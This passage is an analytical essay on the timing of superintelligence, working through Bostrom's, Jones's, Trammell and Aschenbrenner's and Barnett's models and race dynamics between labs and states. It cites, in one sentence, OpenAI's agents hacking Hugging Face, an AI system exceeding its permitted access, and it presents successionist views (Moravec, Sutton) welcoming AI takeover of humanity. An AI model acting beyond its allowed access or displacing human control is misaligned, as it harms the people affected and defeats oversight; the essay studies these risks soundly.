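People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many economists and philosophers think it should, the best launch date in Bostrom's models is therefore earlier. He considers an opposing view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would shift priority to the young and justify waiting longer.

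Bostrom thinks accepting death in old age appeals to us mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. So even old people in poor health usually put a high value on staying alive.

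### Wealth instead of years

Charles Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) can support similar conclusions or much more cautious ones, mainly because it starts from the value of extra wealth instead of extra years of life.

In the simpler model from the last section, with growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% for each year of use, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10%/1% = 10). A year of life starts out worth about six times a year's consumption, and that ratio rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which is the risk aversion in the last section's table.

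If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then with log utility (a curvature of 1) the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c). That reaches ten only when c is e^4, or about 55, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when people are 57% richer. Jones finds that society should then use the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 4%.

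Changing the curvature from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%, and nobody knows the right curvature for a choice like this. Economists have mostly estimated it from individuals' choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that there is little precedent for applying such estimates to the survival of humanity, and urges caution about the results.

Bostrom also allows for curvature, but he applies it to years of life and sets it at only 0.26. Jones's cautious society also accepts much more risk when AI lengthens lives. A person who expects AI to make us rich but not to keep us alive should therefore take little comfort from Bostrom's argument.

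In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Gilson (2024) reports that Jones expects people in poor countries to tolerate more risk than people in rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them. Jones stresses that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

The models described here leave out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025, after correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice under some of the assumptions.

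### Whether 97% is acceptable

People could take Bostrom's simplest model to mean that he finds a 97% chance of extinction acceptable, a view that would be easy to make look monstrous if he held it. He says in a footnote that the probability of doom could, more generally, be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simplest model. Hardly anyone would support that plan, and the original gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to carry on.

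Bostrom has replied that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The paper also warns that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

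This is a fair defense of the 97% figure, which isn't in the later models anyway. But the risks taken in those models would still appall many people. With all three complications in the table above and an initial risk of 50%, people launch when the chance of extinction is still about 21%.

Haggstrom, a Swedish statistician who has long admired Bostrom's work, is angrier about the disclaimers than about the arithmetic. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". In his view, readers come away thinking that speed is good, and if anybody objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also points out that in some cases the best choice in the models is to launch at once despite a 95% risk. This is true, but only when people don't discount the future and safety research achieves nothing.

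A commenter made a similar complaint when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view. He agreed that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and they can do so honestly, but Bostrom doesn't always make clear that he is doing this. He calls surgery the right analogy for superintelligence without adding that it is right only if we ignore future people. In one version of the paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible".

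### Other ways to live longer

Researchers might find ways to slow or reverse aging without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. People alive today would then have less reason to accept the risks of launching AGI soon, just as a patient shouldn't have risky surgery if a safe pill will be available next year. Bostrom agrees. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer. In a model where the death rate drops to its post-AGI level before launch, the best pause reaches 43 years in the riskiest case if people discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

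He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his thresholds depend on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that medicine alone will let people alive today reach 1,400. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the threshold in the simplest model falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is 49%.

Bostrom replies to this objection that anti-aging medicine has progressed slowly so far, and that new treatments would take time to reach most of the world. Some critics suggest freezing people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anybody signs up. He agrees that progress in either area would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. Somebody who accepts his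 argument but dislikes the gamble therefore has a reason to fund research on aging.

### What people alive today care about

Even if only existing people matter, it doesn't follow that only the length and quality of their own lives matter. Haggstrom suspects that most ordinary people would think you were mad if you asked them what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to impose the gamble on them because a calculation shows they ought to want it.

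Bostrom notes that an old person who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. But young people may want an earlier launch for the sake of parents and grandparents who have little time left, so he thinks concern for family roughly cancels out.

That reply doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes but leaves them to a separate analysis of extinction risk. But people alive today have these wishes, so a person-affecting view that respected what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, would have to include them.

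Including them could make a large difference. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the danger each year. In the second model, which has no discounting, people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is about 774 years. If they had a fairly modest concern for what happens after their own deaths, and would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

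Another commenter on LessWrong objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, in which case we would probably not be here. Bostrom responded that governments already act mostly for their current citizens and care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. But governments still care somewhat about future people. They plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily.

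Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper that, if future people count, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

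## What the long-term future implies for building or waiting

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an apparent reason to hurry. If people could one day settle other stars, every delay wastes lives those stars could have supported. On his more cautious assumptions, ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

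Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds 10 million years to its expected length. We would lose one part in 100 million of that future by delaying ten years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

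This argument takes an impersonal view, in which future lives count even if who lives them, or whether they exist, depends on our choice. (The phrase can be confusing. As EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, some writers use it for the cost of extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

Bostrom's argument supports delaying advanced AI but not giving it up forever. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that without advanced AI, humanity would stagnate permanently and probably never reach the stars. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument should regard a permanent ban as a disaster too, unless people could reach the stars some other way.

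The billion years are also an assumption. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, explains the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to it. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries (0.8/0.2). Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. In this simple model, the gain is never more than one century, however high the risk. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore has astronomical value only if later centuries are very safe. Many people who worry about extinction believe they will be, and say we are living through a "time of perils".

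### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with each advance

Waiting lowers the total risk only if humanity is fairly safe while it waits. A superintelligence that worked as intended might protect people from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so delaying it prolongs their exposure to those threats. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if not.

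*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader case for speed. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner summed up their conclusion as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe per year. These yearly risks add up to a cumulative risk X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). Suppose people must get through 100 years of dangerous technology, at a risk of 0.1% a year, before they invent technology that makes them safe. X is then 0.1, and their chance of survival is about 90%. If they develop technology twice as fast, they spend 50 years in danger, and their chance of survival rises to about 95%.

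Stopping technological development for good makes catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one if it never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to reliving the past century, with its nuclear standoffs, again and again. If no technology ever makes people safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster development doesn't make survival less likely in that case either.

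They expect safety because people buy more of it as they get richer. Extra consumption matters less to richer people and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption to reduce the danger. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution do when countries develop. Long-run survival is possible in their main model only if risk aversion is above 1. The same assumption makes society so cautious about AI in Jones's work.

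In one simulation, the risk to humanity's survival is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. This gain is large if the future is a billion years long, but small compared with most estimates of the risk from AI.

So far, the danger depends on how long people live with a technology, as with nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Transition risk comes from each new advance, such as switching on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. If people run five experiments that each have a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 10% whether they take five years or fifty. Speed makes no difference unless people use the extra time to make the experiments safer, but stopping after two experiments would cut the risk to about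 4%. (Models of pacing AI, such as the one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, use the same distinction.)

Experiments may also be more dangerous when people rush them. Suppose that doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. The dangerous period lasts half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). With pure state risk, ζ is 0 and the total halves. If ζ is 1, the total stays the same, and if ζ is 2, it doubles. These results hold if nobody responds to the extra danger. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner respond by spending more on safety, speed lowers the risk in more cases, though they warn that their model exaggerates this effect.

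Presenting the paper in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner said that even someone who cares only about lowering total risk should prefer faster AI if they believe that:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board
- the danger depends mainly on the state of technology, or doesn't rise much faster than the speed of progress
- policymakers will make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

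Somebody who fears losing control of superintelligence has good reason to doubt the second belief, because they mostly fear the arrival of the first system that could take over, which is a transition risk. The third is also hard to believe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work arguing that governments do far less about existential risk than they should.

They also give an example in which speeding up technology can turn possible survival into certain catastrophe. Protective measures improve over time at a rate nobody can speed up, and the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the total risk is finite when k is below 1, so survival is possible, and infinite when k is above 1, so catastrophe is certain. People who think alignment research can't keep up with AI companies fear something like this. In one scenario in *The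 Economics of p(doom)*, AI runs the world without trying to reduce the danger, and faster growth itself raises the yearly risk of extinction.

Standing still may also be safer than the argument implies. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates put the chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 19%. One commenter on an early version of the paper removed AI and unforeseen dangers from that total, reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, and was left with between 0.3% and 4%. With risk that low, a few decades of waiting would be worth the added danger if they made AI much safer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the same early version, another commenter asked why the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI mostly think about the next 20 to 100.

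In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took the paper to mean that leaders should outrun risk instead of slowing down. But a positive rate can still be slow, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest rate may be limited if hurried experiments are more dangerous. They also said in their January talk that their result doesn't bear on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. The result is a good argument against freezing all technology forever, but few people who want to stop superintelligence are asking for that.

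### If AI carried on without us

*Astronomical Waste* treats extinction as the loss of everything valuable in the future. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects that this fits an asteroid, which could leave nobody behind, much better than an AI takeover. AIs that killed or displaced humans might go on to build a civilization across many galaxies, and if they had feelings or preferences that mattered morally, an impartial utilitarian would have to count them. In the earlier rule, C (the value of a catastrophe) might then be close to B (the value of success).

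The argument for delay therefore needs another premise, that a future led by humans would be better than one led by AI. Barnett accepts that this premise could be defended, for example by arguing that AIs won't be conscious. But he thinks most people who want a delay haven't defended it and are relying on an unstated preference for their own species.

Barnett has said that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, because eight billion people would die, and that he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. But he doesn't think it would be as bad as losing all future civilization. He also gives special weight to people who already exist, and wants them to benefit from the medical progress that AI could bring. He thinks delay would make sense for them if extinction were likely, but that speeding up looks better if the risk is below about 15%.

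Some people who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the missing premise. One said that humans clearly matter morally, but that we don't know whether AIs will. Another argued that our children will probably care about much of what we care about, because they share our genes and culture, and that AIs probably won't. This person also thought that people alive now have obligations to the next generation and no right to give its influence to machines. Barnett answered that the AIs people actually build will learn from human data, so their values won't be arbitrary. He thought that without evidence about which civilization would be better, we should suspend judgment.

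Suspending judgment about whether an AI-led future would be worse than a human-led one rarely makes delay a mistake. Suppose an AI-led future would be 99% as good. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is then worth only a hundredth as much as before, but it still justifies a delay of 100,000 years. On the impersonal view, Barnett's objection works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or if the AI-led one is better. If we have no idea whether AIs would be conscious, we have a reason to wait and find out, since on this view waiting loses so little value. Barnett is still right that the premise needs an argument.

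### Looking forward to machine successors

Barnett would be horrified if AI wiped out humanity, but a few prominent researchers have welcomed the prospect of machines replacing us. These successionists expect AI to displace humans and support building it because of what would come next, whereas most people who fear catastrophe but support building AI do so despite the danger.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he suggested that reasoning robots could be seen as "a worthy successor". In a 1995 *Wired* article excerpted by Elon University, he said the robots would be a continuation of us rather than our demise, and would no more cause our extinction than children cause the extinction of adults.

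Somebody who agrees with Moravec could expect humans to disappear and still give a very low p(doom), because they wouldn't call that doom. Moravec's comparison of machines to our children is fair if people gradually choose to become machines or to have fewer children. It is very poor if machines kill everyone now alive, because children don't usually kill their parents.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, was more candid about the possible violence. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he announced that his team was starting to build an artificial brain. He later predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to prevent it, and "Cyborgs" would want to become such machines themselves. He expected a war between Cosmists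 and Terrans to kill billions of people late this century. He has mostly sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has given the clearest recent argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton reasoned that:

1. No single authority or consensus decides how humanity runs the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
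3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He sees this as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he urges people to embrace AI with courage and a sense of adventure. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that people shouldn't resist their rise.

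Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good or that anyone should hasten it. Patel accepted the steps but wasn't reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted people to give AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This concession is important because the catastrophes most people fear from AI would be imposed on them.

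### Changing whose lives count

An example from Barnett's exchange with one of his critics shows how much depends on whose lives count. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and pausing for a decade would halve that risk. Barnett estimated that 680 million people whom AI-driven medicine could have saved would die during the pause. The table compares these deaths with the benefit of the pause on three views, using a population of 8.2 billion and a future of a billion years.

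| Whose lives count | Expected gain from the pause | Cost of the pause | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 82 million lives | 680 million lives | Don't pause |
| Future people too, if an AI-led future is worth nothing | 10 million years of civilization | 10 years of civilization | Pause |
| Future people and AIs, if both futures are equally good | No years of civilization | 10 years of civilization | Don't pause |

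The risk and the effect of pausing are the same in every row. The figure of 680 million is generous to Barnett's side because it assumes AI would quickly save everyone who would otherwise die. But his conclusion for the first row would hold even if AI saved only a fifth of them. The critic agreed that if future lives don't count, pausing is a bad idea when it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But the critic expected a larger reduction, and also wanted humanity to survive for its own sake.

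The best length for a pause can change just as much. In the last section's example, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay was eight months. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should replace the 2.5% annual death rate in that calculation with the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, they should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes 29 years.

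In another forum discussion, a writer said he thought superintelligence was much more likely than not to kill everyone. Someone asked him why, at such a high risk, it mattered whether extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths, since those deaths alone would surely outweigh the lives AI could save. He replied that this was far from obvious. If only people alive today count and safe AGI is more than 50 years away, most of them would die before it arrived, so building AGI sooner could be better even with a just under 50% risk of killing everyone. He thought it unreasonable to ignore future people. If he did ignore them, he would probably still want some slowdown, but he would argue for it less forcefully.

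The questioner then noticed that it is strange to care only about "people alive today." Anyone who would mind the deaths of children born between now and 2035 already cares about some future people. Another participant suggested that one could count everyone alive when the catastrophe happens without counting all the descendants they might have had.

The writer also objected to the rule that a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point. A society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. A third participant answered that people would face this trade-off only once, since there probably won't be other technologies that offer much longer lives in exchange for giving up human control.

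That participant thought waiting about ten years to build vastly superhuman AI probably made sense even under the one-point rule. But he gave only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much to reduce the risk as that rule would justify. If he is right, people who care only about the living and people who care about the distant future disagree about how long to wait, but both should want more caution than they are likely to get.

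## Building because others will build anyway

Some people building general AI want the world to be far more cautious about it than it is likely to be. Most of them say they are building it because others will do so anyway, and it is better to have careful people among the builders.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its AI models to have, includes a short version of this argument. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to develop it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused labs working on the most capable systems than leave that work to developers who care less about safety.

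This is a good bet only if:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the careful developer takes part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely.
3. Taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.

Anthropic has said something in support of each. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

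Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Selling Claude pays for this work, and Anthropic expects commercial success to give it more influence over policy and over how other companies behave.

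Anthropic conceded in 2023 that safety research on large models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It said it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

### Should anyone build it, and should I?

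A person can give opposite answers to "Should anybody build superintelligence?" and "Should my company build it, given that others will?" Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, does so in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that general AI will destroy humanity's future. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable reason to try is that somebody else may build it otherwise. He would prefer enforceable limits that stop everyone until researchers understand much better how to make it safe.

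Suppose a lab expects a 22% chance of catastrophe if it stays out of the race, 20% if it joins, and 1% if every company stops. It should prefer that everyone stop, but if they won't, it should join. It can therefore sincerely campaign to end the race while taking part in it. With 8.2 billion people alive, the two-percentage-point difference between joining and staying out amounts to about 160 million expected lives.

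The two points have to come from somewhere. Perhaps the lab's rivals would cause a catastrophe 22% of the time if one of them finished first, the lab itself would cause one only 12% of the time, and the lab has a one-in-five chance of finishing first. The total risk is then

0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 22% = 20%.

The benefit is the lab's chance of winning (20%) multiplied by how much safer it is than its rivals (10 points). A lab that always came second would have to reduce the risk in some other way, for example by publishing safety research that its rivals use.

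It isn't clear that any company has a 10-point advantage. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why an explosion in machine intelligence would make everyone safer if it began at Anthropic. This is a good question, since Evan Hubinger admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning such an intelligence. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says it is partly through luck that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

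### When joining makes things worse

Joining could also bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for safety research. Suppose each year of research removes a tenth of the danger, as in many of Bostrom's examples. If joining hastens superintelligence by t years, the risk is

20% / 0.9^t.

The figure is 21.1% if superintelligence arrives six months sooner and 22.2% if it arrives a year sooner. Beyond about 11 months, the lost research outweighs the benefit of having a careful lab in the race.

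If safety research removes a fifth of the danger each year, a lab that builds increases the overall danger once it hastens the race by more than about five months. If research removes a twentieth each year, the threshold is about 22 months. A lab that believes safety research is going well should therefore worry more about hastening the race.

Eleven months is a lot for one company to add when several others are already spending heavily. But safety-minded people may already have hastened AI considerably. According to Anthropic, members of its founding team worked out in 2019 that AI gets predictably better as developers make models larger and train them on more data. They then led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

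Another competitor could also make everyone less careful. In the example, the benefit disappears if rivals respond to the new lab by taking less care and their risk rises from 22% to 24.5%. If the pressure affects the careful lab too, the benefit disappears once every lab's risk rises by a tenth. This seems a more serious threat to the argument than a few months of lost research.

Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic makes the race somewhat worse but thinks it probably does more good than harm. AI companies can study frightening behavior in frontier models, publish evidence of it, set good standards and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic, but he notes that this thought experiment can mislead because we also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is less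 sure of his conclusion than he would like.

### How a race makes careful people reckless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained why developers might take enormous risks even if they understand the danger.

In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing to a rival with a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

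Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. It therefore holds back as long as e × s is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken.

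If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same small lead but enmity of only 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety. These figures are illustrative, but they show that how careful a team can be depends on its lead and on how much its rivals hate losing.

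Adding teams tends to make the race more dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make it safer by entering. More surprisingly, better information about the teams' capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous, because teams in a close race then know they have to cut corners on safety.

Employees of AI companies describe something similar. Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm them too much. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

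According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Jacob Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat rivals, but he worried that it would as the pressure grew. Anthropic says it is taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training while they investigated what their models had done in security tests.

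### When countries would rather stop

People often make the same argument about countries, saying that if the United States stops, China will get superintelligence first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban. In 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

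In the Armstrong model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates as much as possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

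The table shows one state's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas. The two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and they are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone.

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
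| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Stable outcomes | Both race | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both paused. When C is 3, a state wants to pause if it trusts its rival to pause and to race if it doesn't. When C is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

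To find the condition for a stable halt, let P be a state's chance of winning if both pause, R its chance if it races while the other pauses, and s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. A mutual pause is stable if, for both states,

R × (1 − s) × (1 + C) ≥ W × (R − P).

The right side is the increase in a state's chance of winning if it breaks the pause. The left side is what it loses because some of its wins turn into catastrophes. In the table, breaking the pause raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The condition becomes 0.123 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.318, so C must be at least about 1.6.

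That condition isn't very demanding. A government whose C is 1.6 would accept up to a 39% risk of catastrophe to win a race it would otherwise certainly lose. Any government more cautious than that should keep to a pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. The threshold for C falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or if states are twice as uncertain about what superintelligence requires.

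A state that is behind has more reason to cheat on a mutual pause. If one state has a modest lead (0.1 on the paper's scale), it keeps to the pause when C is at least 0.4, but the other state does so only when C is at least 2.8. The United States might therefore need to make China more afraid of the technology, or less afraid of losing, before it could rely on a pause.

The model's assumptions favor moratoriums. In the model, a pause removes all the danger, and one of the states still ends up with safe superintelligence. Each state also chooses only once, and according to the paper, more players would probably make a stable halt less likely. The biggest practical problem is that governments act on the danger they perceive. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China dismissed their worries as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek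 Who Quit Anthropic*. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president.

### A prediction that can come true because people believe it

If every company builds because it expects the others to build, their expectations may be self-fulfilling. Coxon described an atmosphere at Anthropic of "almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Bengio (2026) quotes this description in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* and rejects the idea that American companies must race China or each other.

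The benefit of a careful lab joining the race depends on whether joining makes a halt less likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 22% if the race continues without the lab and 20% if it continues with the lab. Suppose also that a halt would remove the danger, and that there is a 30% chance everyone will agree to one if the lab stays out. The total risk if it stays out is then 0.7 × 22%, or 15.4%. If joining reduces the chance of a halt to 20%, the total risk is 0.8 × 20%, or 16%, so joining increases the total risk even though it makes the race safer.

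Joining could also make a halt more likely, because a leading company may be more persuasive than an outsider when it says that its own product is too dangerous. If joining raised the chance of a halt to 35%, the total risk would fall to 13%.

Events in September 2026 gave some support to each side. Hindustan Times reports that within days of Coxon's resignation, leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down, and Amodei, who proposed a way to pace development, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI research. But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28.

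One objection to joining is that companies should follow the policy they want everyone to follow, as people should in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will keep building whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This is a reasonable argument against shutting down alone, but not against an enforceable agreement, which Carlsmith also wants. Mint quotes a similar concern from Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if "the least cautious actors" caught up.

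People have held back other technologies. In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace listed human cloning, genetic engineering of babies, nuclear power and geoengineering, among others. Grace thought human genetic engineering was an especially good example, because countries have mostly left it alone without an agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

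None of these offers as much money or military power as general AI, and restraint has failed before when countries feared each other. Bengio recalls that the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither the Americans nor the Soviets would leave the race first. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge program to make them.

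But although the 1946 plan failed, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Imperfect or temporary restraint on AI could be useful too. In our example, a slowdown that gave safety researchers one more year would cut the risk from 22% to 19.8%, a slightly larger reduction than the careful lab achieves by joining. If the lab joined and the slowdown happened anyway, the risk would be 18%. Someone who says a permanent global halt is impossible may be right, but they also need to show that joining wouldn't hinder a short delay.

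### Working at a company you think is dangerous

People deciding whether to work at an AI company often reason that someone else would do the job if they didn't. Whether this is a good excuse depends on how they differ from their replacement. If an engineer's work would bring superintelligence forward by ten days, and a replacement's would bring it forward by nine, taking the job hastens it by only one day.

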